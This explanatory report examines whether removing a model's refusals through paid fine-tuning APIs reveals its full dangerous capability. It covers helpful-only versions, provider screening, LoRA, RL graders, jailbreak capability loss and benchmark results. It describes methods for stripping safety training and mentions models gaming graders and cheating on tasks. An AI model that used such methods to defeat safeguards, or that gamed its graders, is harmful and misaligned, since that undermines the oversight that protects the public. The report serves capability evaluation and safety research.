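# Whether removing refusals by API fine-tuning reveals a model's full dangerous capability

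## What is being measured when refusals are removed?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test how much an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or working with a dangerous pathogen. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them before releasing a new large language model, and governments and independent organisations run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be. But the companies also train their models to refuse hazardous requests, so a model will refuse many of the questions in a test made up of such requests, and it gets no marks for those questions.

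*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a refusal as a non-informative response to a user's query. The model can refuse because its developer trained it to decline, or separate programs called classifiers can scan the traffic and substitute a stock reply when they detect something harmful. In both cases the tester gets no useful answer and cannot tell from the score whether the model is able to do the task.

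In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with its model in September, whether the model beats experts depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical, mostly unwritten know-how of biological laboratory work, and OpenAI compares the result with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%. The effect was smaller on three related tests, where the same adjustment added between 4 and 15 points and moved none of the scores across its threshold.

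The adjusted figure is only an upper bound, and it rises whenever a developer makes a model refuse more often, even if the model's knowledge hasn't increased. OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training.

Evaluators can partly avoid refusals by asking milder questions. Bowen and colleagues used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are close to hazardous knowledge but draw almost no refusals. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15% of these, and GPT-4o with half. So multiple-choice questions can give a lower bound on what a model knows. They are much less useful for testing the long, multi-step tasks with tools that worry evaluators most,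 because harmless equivalents of those tasks are hard to write.

### The helpful-only version, and who gets to test it

The direct remedy is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Making one requires fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at a task and is rewarded for the better ones. Developers can use either method to teach a model to refuse, and the experiments in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) confirm that either can also teach it to comply. A helpful-only version is one that the developer itself has trained to comply with all requests, for internal testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)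 similarly defines it as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one.

The helpful-only version is better thought of as a variant of the released model with its own training history than as the model before its safety training. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case no earlier model without safety training exists and the developer must make the helpful-only version on purpose. On tests the released model is willing to attempt, the helpful-only version can score slightly higher or lower. On a protein-function test, OpenAI measured 0.40 for the released Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. On another biological prediction test, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45 respectively.

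When a released model refuses a task, its test result can greatly understate what the underlying model can do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026, and OpenAI switched off its external biological filters for the tests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch version still refused one hazardous multi-step task outright, while the "railfree" (helpful-only) version outperformed every model that SecureBio had previously tried on it.

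A model can also refuse a task that it is unable to do. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic described a test of running an influence campaign on which the helpful-only version stayed well below the level that an autonomous operation would need. The fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would not have revealed this inability.

Outsiders seldom get helpful-only versions of a model, which don't refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly test the model that refuses, and that companies typically keep the helpful-only versions private for safety reasons. An evaluator with bad intentions could, for example, use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack. Access had improved only partly by January 2026, when Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that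 outside evaluators can often only send queries and read the answers. OpenAI's stated policy is to give outside testers public or production-ready models by default, and helpful-only ones where an evaluation needs them, under non-disclosure agreements and security controls.

Developers do sometimes give outside evaluators this kind of access, as SecureBio's case shows. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, also received a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood that review as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions. Still, developers choose who gets this access, and they give it to only a few established organisations.

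Other researchers have sometimes removed a model's refusals through a fine-tuning API, a developer's paid service that trains a closed model on a customer's data without handing over the weights (the numbers that make up the model). A closed model whose refusals an outsider has removed this way is called an API-tuned model. In the taxonomy that Charnock and colleagues propose, unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data counts as deeper access than permission to query a helpful-only model. Oddly, an outsider may thus find it easier to buy a restricted form of the deeper access than to obtain the shallower one.

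### Three meanings of "full capability"

People can mean at least three things by "all that a model can do," and whether an API-tuned model shows it depends on which one they mean.

The narrowest measure is how well the released model performs on the requests it accepts, including hazardous ones worded so that it doesn't refuse them. This is roughly what a malicious customer with an ordinary account could exploit.

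"Full dangerous capability" can also mean the score of the helpful-only version. Refusals have little effect on this score, and the test can include tasks that the released model refuses, which is why OpenAI reports helpful-only scores when it assesses the most severe biological risks. But the score still depends on the same things as any other score, such as how cheating is counted. Despite its privileged access, METR could not settle on a figure for the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR did not consider either number robust.

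In its widest sense, a model's full dangerous capability includes what it could do after training on the hazardous task itself. OpenAI tested this with gpt-oss, whose weights it released publicly, by fine-tuning the model to see whether a malicious actor could raise it to the "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity. Outside experts reviewed the method but did not repeat the work, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure. OpenAI describes its capability results for Astra as a lower bound, since further fine-tuning, among other things, could produce higher results.

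Training a model to comply gives it no practice at the task. An API-tuned model could therefore score the same as the helpful-only version and still fall far short of what a determined effort to train it on the task would produce. The importance of that shortfall depends on the threat. The widest meaning of "full dangerous capability" applies to someone who has stolen the weights and has money to train the model further, while someone who only talks a deployed chatbot into answering gets no more than the narrowest.

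In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define terms that make part of this more precise. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In their example, translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a particular party, such as a developer or an auditor, if a prompt that brings it out exists but that party does not know it.

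A skill in a model that refuses requests can be hidden from an auditor but obvious to a developer who knows how to elicit it. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has found yet might reveal it.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of "possess" also has a gap. It excludes capabilities that no reasonable prompt reveals but that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Elicitation means any method used to get a model to perform as well as it can. If refusal training were so thorough that no wording got past it, the model would not possess the hazardous skill under this definition, even if a few hours of fine-tuning restored it. Skills that appear only after API fine-tuning fall into this gap. It is also not always clear whether fine-tuning has uncovered a skill or taught it afresh. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in their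 own experiments by deliberately hiding skills in what they call password-locked models.

### The recovered share and the "evil twin"

To compare results across experiments it helps to have one number for how much of a suppressed ability a method brings back. The recovered share is

recovered share = (tuned score − suppressed score) / (reference score − suppressed score)

The suppressed score is the model's score while refusals, or whatever else holds it back, are still in place. The tuned score is its score after the elicitation method under study, and the reference score represents the ability that the method is meant to reach.

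In an invented example, a released model scores 20% on a hazardous test because it refuses most of the questions. The developer's helpful-only version scores 60%, and an outsider's API-tuned model scores 50%. The recovered share is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. The share is 0 if tuning leaves the score unchanged and 1 if it closes the gap. It is above 1 if the tuned model beats the helpful-only version, and negative if tuning damages the model so badly that it scores lower than when it refused.

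The missing quarter may be due to the API-tuned model still refusing some questions, or to the tuning having made it worse at answering them. The recovered share also depends heavily on the choice of reference. If training aimed at the hazardous task would have raised the score to 80%, and we used that as the reference, the recovered share would be (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or half. When the suppressed and reference scores are close, the share is nearly meaningless because small errors change it so much. With scores of 20% and 25%, a two-point error in the tuned score changes the share by 0.4.

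In practice, an outsider who uses a fine-tuning API because they lack a helpful-only version usually doesn't know the reference score. In the invented case, they see the score rise from 20% to 50% but can't tell whether it is still 10 points below the reference or 40.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), from Bowen and colleagues' research organisation, FAR.AI, makes a strong claim about what such tuning achieves. Based on fine-tuning experiments with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it concludes that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as the simultaneous release of its "evil twin", which is "equally capable as the original model" and can be put to any malicious use within its capabilities. The claim covers both open-weight models and closed models that can be fine-tuned through an API.

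Read literally, the claim is that the twin can do whatever the original could do if it complied fully. This covers only the narrower meanings of full capability, because the phrase "within its capabilities" leaves out anything that training on hazardous tasks might add. If the helpful-only score is a fair estimate of how the original would perform if it complied fully, an equally capable twin has a recovered share of 1, and the invented 0.75 would be evidence against the claim.

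The shortfall would hardly count against the warning, because a twin with three quarters of the suppressed ability may still be dangerous enough to justify it. The shortfall matters more for measurement. Suppose a developer has set its danger threshold at 55%, and the helpful-only version scores 60% while the API-tuned model scores 50%. An outsider who took the API-tuned score as the model's full capability would report that the model was safe on this count, although the helpful-only version exceeds the threshold. If the API-tuned model had scored 57%, the outsider could have reported that the threshold was crossed without seeing the helpful-only version, provided the fine-tuning had not itself taught the skill.

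## What can an outside tester control through a fine-tuning API?

An API-tuned model's score depends partly on how well the tuning went, and the tester controls little of that beyond the training examples and a few settings. The provider trains the model on its own machines and checks the data before training and the model afterwards.

### A tuning job from upload to finished model

For a supervised job, the tester writes a file of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 well-made ones. The tester uploads the file and chooses the model and training method. OpenAI's companion guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes an automatic screening that starts when the customer launches a job and that the training file must pass before training begins.

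OpenAI offers three main settings for supervised training. The number of epochs is how many times the model goes through the whole training file. The batch size is how many examples it processes before each adjustment of its weights. The learning-rate multiplier scales the size of each adjustment relative to a rate that OpenAI has chosen. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the settings as epochs, a learning-rate multiplier and "adapter size", which governs how many parameters the training can change.

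After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including violence, advice on illicit acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Otherwise the customer gets a model name to send queries to and checkpoints, which are usable copies of the model from earlier in training. OpenAI keeps only the checkpoints from the last three epochs of a supervised job. Google also returns an address for queries and a set of checkpoints.

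### How the limits can lower a score

The provider's checks make it harder for a tester to get a fully compliant model. If the screening rejects examples that would teach the model to answer the most hazardous requests, the model may keep refusing them and score lower. A model that complies with everything is also more likely to fail the check on the finished model than one that still refuses some requests, so the models that reach the tester may be the ones with some refusals left.

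A tester has to use the few available settings to train the model enough to remove its refusals, but not so much that it memorises its examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends cutting one or two epochs if the answers become less diverse than expected, and raising the learning-rate multiplier if the training doesn't converge. A loss of diversity would hurt most in tests that count the best of several attempts at a problem, because the attempts would resemble each other. The right amount of training is harder to find because testers can't recover every checkpoint. If a five-epoch job produced its best model after the first epoch, the tester would have to pay for a second, shorter job to reproduce it.

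The tester also can't choose the update method, meaning which of the model's weights the training changes and how. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that also sells OpenAI's models, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights *W* as it is and learns a correction to it, so that the tuned model uses

W + BA

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,000, and the training adjusts only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Microsoft's view is that this doesn't significantly affect performance. Google Cloud, which also trains a small subset of parameters, acknowledges that updating all of them can give better results on highly complex tasks.

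A small correction seems to be enough to remove refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lermen and Rogers-Smith used LoRA on Meta's Llama 2-Chat and other open models, and refusals of unsafe instructions fell from 100% to about 1%. Being restricted to a small correction should matter more to a tester who wants to teach the model a difficult hazardous task.

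The tester also cannot change the optimizer, the procedure that uses the model's errors to adjust its weights, or add terms to the training objective. A developer worried about damaging the model's other abilities could add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. OpenAI lets testers control such a penalty only in direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They cannot do so in an ordinary supervised job, and any damage to the model's general ability also lowers its score on hazardous tasks.

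Without the weights, a tester can't look inside the model for signs of capabilities that don't appear in its outputs. The outputs alone may not show whether a wrong answer comes from a missing skill or from the fine-tuning.

Reasoning models pose a further problem because they write out private reasoning before they answer. The tester's demonstrations contain only final answers, and Google Cloud notes that supervised tuning omits the thinking process, so a model might learn to answer hard questions without the reasoning that made it good at them. For RL jobs, OpenAI's training metrics include the number of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) but not the reasoning itself. A tester could see that the reasoning had become much shorter, but not whether the model had become more efficient or had stopped working through the problems.

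A careless test can also lower the score. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned chat model may perform worse than expected if the system message (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) differs from the one in the training data. Many ready-made tests come with their own system message, which may not match the one used in training.

### Reinforcement learning through an API

In RL, the tester supplies problems and a way to score the answers, but does not need to know how to write a good answer. OpenAI's service samples several responses to each problem, and a program called a grader scores each one. The service then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and repeats this process through the dataset.

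The few fixed types of grader can compare the answer with a reference text, run the tester's own Python script on it, or have another model rate it. A formula can combine several of these scores. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the reward depends on whether it picks the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and half on GPT-4o's rating of its explanation. A response with the right label and an explanation rated 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

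OpenAI offered RL fine-tuning for only one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. The Decoder reported at launch that it was available to verified organisations. Microsoft also offered RL on o4-mini, and in May 2026 it listed GPT-5 as a private preview, which ordinary customers couldn't use. AWS supports RL on one closed model, Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, and on two models with public weights, according to its *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Google listed no RL option for Gemini in August 2026.

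OpenAI warns customers that RL can't improve a model that never succeeds at the task, because RL works by reinforcing successes. Nor can it improve a model that refuses every training problem if the grader gives refusals no credit. A tester couldn't remove an OpenAI model's refusals with demonstrations and then build up its skill with RL, because OpenAI offered only RL for o4-mini and didn't offer RL for the models that could be trained on demonstrations. The same was true of the OpenAI models on Microsoft's list.

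An outside tester controls only part of what a developer controls in its own RL runs. The tester can set the number of epochs, the batch size, the learning-rate multiplier and the reasoning effort, and can multiply the computing power used to explore possible answers. OpenAI controls the algorithm, caps the training file at 50,000 examples and screens it. A developer can change any of this, and can also build practice environments for tasks that a customer's grader would struggle to score, such as a long intrusion into a computer network.

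A poor grader can also spoil the result, because the model may learn to earn high rewards without solving the problems. OpenAI tells customers to check for this before they use the model. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the tester's validation problems, so these could be the ones that best exploit the grader's flaws, while ones that solve the problems better are discarded.

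### How much the result varies from run to run

Two tuning jobs can produce noticeably different models even when every setting is the same. Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured this in June 2025 on two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each model separately on two collections of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, each cut to 14,624 examples. They ran each combination for five epochs with each of five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. These runs, plus some more on Llama, produced 150 checkpoints.

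They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from a test called SORRY-Bench and measured the share that each model fulfilled, as judged by another model. Training on harmless data raised compliance substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the random seed.

When Fraser and colleagues ran the test five times on each model, the results generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, made Llama comply more often on average but made no clear difference for Mistral. The training data also had a large effect. Llama was much less compliant after training on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than after training on the answers supplied with them.

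A nine-point swing could change a conclusion. In the invented example from the previous section, where 40 points separated the refusing model from the helpful-only version, it would change the recovered share by more than 20 percentage points. The figures don't transfer directly because Fraser and colleagues studied small models and weren't trying to remove refusals. They also measured compliance, which can differ from ability. For example, when asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a tuned Llama replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judging model counted the request as fulfilled. Still, a tester can't tell from a single tuning run whether its result is unusually high.

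Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the work on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got the opposite result. The tuned models were on average less compliant than the original, though the scores again varied widely. They concluded that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, but couldn't determine whether these acted during or after training. OpenAI offered "supervised fine-tuning" without naming the method. It capped the batch size at 32, half what they had used on the open models, and provided checkpoints only for epochs three, four and five. According to the log for one job, training took about 42 minutes, and OpenAI then spent 13 minutes checking the model against its usage policies. For these reasons they felt they could say little about what fine-tuning itself does to GPT-4o-mini's safety.

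Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged the team's account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten test questions on that subject. The team couldn't resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped the questions. An outsider testing for more dangerous skills could have the same problem even after the fine-tuning succeeds, because the provider can still monitor the tester's questions.

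Repeating a fine-tuning job reduces the uncertainty but costs money. Training one GPT-4o-mini model cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, whose examples are shorter. Fraser and colleagues compared random seeds only on Alpaca, the cheaper of the two.

### Which closed models outsiders can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job, and on 2 July it barred those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs, even from active customers. Existing tuned models will last until their base models shut down, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's service to repeat a published experiment on these models.

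The service had fallen behind OpenAI's releases well before the closure. Its guide to supervised training lists only the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, and as of April 2026 OpenAI had never listed a GPT-5 model for public fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of o4-mini. If OpenAI kept to that date, its API no longer has a model that customers can train with RL.

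As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing Azure customers fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. For everyone else, fine-tuning of these models was due to end in October 2026.

Google's service remains open and is much closer to the frontier, although it has lagged too. In April 2026, no Gemini 3.x model could be tuned, and a customer asked on Google's developer forum when that would change (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (the platform was formerly called Vertex AI) now list supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available, in an entry later than 19 November 2026. By then Google had already begun offering Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a next-generation model, in its code-security tool.

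In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, was the only Anthropic model that customers could fine-tune on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers can also fine-tune several of Amazon's own Nova models. Bedrock sells access without fine-tuning to far newer Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are listed in AWS's *Models at a glance*.

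Results from API fine-tuning usually concern a model well behind the best ones on sale. Publicly tunable models trail by about one generation at Google and two at OpenAI (GPT-4.1 versus GPT-6) and Anthropic (Claude 3 versus Claude 5). If a tuned GPT-4.1 can carry out a hazardous task, its successors probably can too, but its failure wouldn't show that GPT-6 would also fail.

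## How much capability does removing refusals cost?

A model that has stopped refusing may also have become worse at answering. The capability cost is the share of its normal score that a model loses when someone removes or bypasses its refusals:

capability cost = (normal score − score after removal) / normal score

If a model normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and 72% after fine-tuning, the capability loss is (80 − 72) / 80, or 10%. A negative loss means that the score went up. Researchers can measure the normal score on the released model if the test is harmless, but they need a version that doesn't refuse if the test is hazardous.

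Researchers usually calculate the second score only on the questions that the model answers. A model that still refuses half of a test but answers the other half as accurately as before therefore shows no capability loss. This separates two explanations for the gap in the earlier invented example, where the helpful-only version scored 60% and the API-tuned model 50%. If the API-tuned model answered every question, its capability loss was 10/60, or 17%. If it refused a sixth of the questions and got 60% of the rest right, it would also score 50% on the whole test, but with no capability loss. A tester would respond to the first case by training the model more gently and to the second by training it more thoroughly. However, if the model still refuses the hardest questions, this method will underestimate the loss.

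### Measuring the cost with harmless questions

The capability lost by removing refusals is hard to measure on hazardous questions, because marking the answers takes experts and outsiders rarely have a version of the model that would give them a baseline score. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

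The researchers first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school maths word problems from GSM8K, and some competition maths. The 70-billion-parameter (70B) model got 79.2% of the biology questions and 93.9% of the school maths problems right. They then made the models refuse either biology or maths, using a standing instruction or SFT on questions paired with refusals. After SFT, the 70B model refused 95.5% of the school maths problems. Finally, they removed or bypassed the refusals in several ways and marked the answers the models then gave.

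For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training to produce refusals. They had another model rewrite maths problems around sensitive subjects without changing the calculations, and Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Odd wording alone might make a problem harder, so they measured Haiku's baseline score on a second set of rewrites that were equally odd but harmless, with unicorns and potions in place of the sensitive subjects.

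Fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy. Prompt attacks, which use special wording to get answers from a model without changing its weights, reduced it by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. A 91% reduction would take the 70B model from solving 94% of the school maths problems to solving about 8%. The largest reduction on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. An attack's success rate at getting answers was a poor guide to whether those answers were right, since attacks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

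Two checks suggest that the training to refuse did not itself damage the models. When a standing instruction had caused the refusals, a simple counter-instruction restored the answers with no loss of accuracy. An 8B model trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on humanities and social science questions, compared with 83.6% before that training.

An API tester should probably expect a larger capability loss than the near-zero one found for fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues removed the refusals by training on correct answers to questions in the refused subject, which could have taught the models some maths or biology and so hidden any loss. A tester who trains on general examples of compliance doesn't give the model this practice in the subject. The refusals had also been added recently to two open models, and may be easier to remove than the safety training that a developer builds into a commercial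 model over many stages.

### Scores before and after API fine-tuning

For closed models, the evidence is mostly ordinary benchmark scores from before and after fine-tuning. Zhan, Fang and colleagues published an early set in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023). After they fine-tuned GPT-4 through the API, it gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 prohibited requests, up from 6.8%. They then gave both versions five standard tests unrelated to those requests.

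| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | Capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (share of answers that are informative) | 98.5% | 99.6% | −1.1% |
| AGIEval (questions from human exams) | 53.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 82.0% | 81.3% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 37% | 35% | 5.4% |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reading) | 85.1% | 82.1% | 3.5% |

GPT-3.5 changed even less on most of the tests. The gain on TruthfulQA may be a side effect of the tuning, because a model that declines fewer questions will give more informative answers.

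GPT-4's largest loss was in maths, the test that most needs step-by-step working, but its score before fine-tuning was suspiciously low. Nikolić and colleagues measured 82.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on problems from the same set. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 test gave GPT-4 little chance to work through the problems. If so, the original model was performing far below its ability, and the comparison could not have shown whether fine-tuning damaged its reasoning.

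Palisade Research's *BadGPT-4o* reports no loss of performance in an API-tuned GPT-4o, either on tinyMMLU, a shortened MMLU, or in open-ended answers.

The "evil twin" claim rests on a broader comparison in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which gives MMLU results for four OpenAI models after several kinds of fine-tuning. Three scored about the same as before. GPT-4.1-mini lost accuracy under every kind of fine-tuning, so the cause was probably something about that model or the training settings rather than one bad set of examples. FAR.AI's researchers suggest that some models may need more careful tuning.

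The MMLU test had only 570 questions, ten from each subject. The model was told to begin its response with the letter of the correct answer, and responses were limited to 100 tokens. A model that answers this way does hardly any reasoning first, so the score mostly reflects what it can recall. With 570 questions, the 95% margin of error for a model that gets 80% right is also about 3 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a capability loss of 2% or 3%.

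*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports the most favourable result on harder material. It found that fine-tuned models with at least 14 billion parameters kept more than 95% of their capability on standard benchmarks, whereas earlier methods had reduced performance on reasoning tests by over 25%.

### Damage that multiple-choice scores can miss

Experiments on open models have found capability losses that a test like MMLU wouldn't detect. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions barely changed. But when the models answered 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, a judging model typically rated the fine-tuned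 versions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals.

The two results are compatible because of how Dombrowski and colleagues scored the multiple-choice test. They counted the model's answer as whichever of the letters A to D it rated most probable as its first token. This method produces an answer even from a model that would have refused, but it can't detect damage that appears only when the model has to write several sentences, as most real requests require.

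The training, rather than the absence of refusals, seems to have caused this damage. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the ratings, while a method that removes refusals without training left the answers about as good as before. That method requires the weights, so an API customer can't use it. The loss was smaller in the larger models, which fits with Palisade finding no loss in GPT-4o's open-ended answers.

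Fine-tuning can also weaken step-by-step reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that, after fine-tuning on other material, all three models it studied were less accurate on GSM8K when they worked through the problems in steps.

Fine-tuning can make models that write out their reasoning before answering stop doing so altogether. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small open reasoning models on chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but no separate reasoning section, as is usual in fine-tuning data. By the end, two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, never produced complete reasoning before answering a chemistry question. Their chemistry scores still rose to between 50% and 57%, so someone who looked only at the scores would have thought the training had succeeded.

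The damage showed in school maths, which wasn't in the training data. With its default format, Qwen3-8B still reasoned well but no longer did so reliably. It reasoned properly before only 60% of its answers. It got 98% of those right but only 80% overall, which implies that it got just over half of the others right.

Twist and colleagues prevented much of this by leaving the blank reasoning section out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, but this worked less well on one of the four models. Someone who runs their own training can make that change, but an API customer depends on the provider having made it. The experiment used harmless data and wasn't an attempt to remove refusals, but it shows that the risk is real for a service like Google's, where supervised tuning leaves out the thinking process. The before-and-after scores for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini couldn't have revealed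 this problem, because none of these models writes a separate reasoning section.

How much damage fine-tuning does also depends on how hard the tester pushes for compliance. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine methods to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of method and model. For each pairing, they selected the version that gave the most harmful answers without losing more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Every model had at least one highly compliant version within that limit. When they dropped the limit and selected for harmful answers alone, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a relative drop of 69%. It looked more dangerous by the usual measures of compliance, although it had lost most of the ability that would make it useful to an attacker.

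So refusals can be removed with little loss of capability, but finding the settings that do this may take a search. An API tester who pays for every job and has three settings to vary will probably try far fewer than 40 combinations. The 10% limit is also looser than "equally capable" suggests, since a model could lose almost a tenth of its score and still pass.

Hossain and colleagues defend using a single multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, on the grounds that its scores move together with those of other tests. When MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, tests of maths, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. A fall in MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning sign, but these figures don't show that a model with a steady MMLU-Pro score has kept its other abilities.

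### Recall and reasoning under prompt attacks

The best comparison of recall with reasoning comes from prompt attacks, which don't change the model's weights. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested 28 of these attacks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used five biology and science benchmarks that the models answer without being jailbroken, so the unaltered questions gave a normal score. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

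On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions.

To check that the difference had to do with reasoning, they measured how much reasoning raises scores on each benchmark. They compared an unattacked model's score when it had to answer at once with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added 1.1 percentage points on WMDP biology and 24.7 on GPQA Diamond. The table lists the benchmarks in order of this gain, with the scores of the weakest and strongest models averaged over the attacks.

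| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5, normal and attacked | Cost | Opus 4.6 (maximum thinking), normal and attacked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 points | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 points | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT, text only (practical virology) | 7.5 points | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
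| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 17.2 points | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 points | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |

Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its score on nearly every benchmark. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the weaker model often failing to understand the altered prompt and so never reaching the question. The stronger models mostly understood the prompt, and they tended to lose more on benchmarks where reasoning mattered more. Opus's average loss was low despite a large loss on CloningScenarios, and without that benchmark it would be about 3.5%. The link between reasoning and larger losses rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive.

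It also fits poorly with the earlier results. Nikolić and colleagues did not find that models lost more capability on harder maths, and two of the most damaging attacks caused the largest losses on the school problems. They also did not find that larger Llama models lost less. The two groups used different attacks and different model families, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

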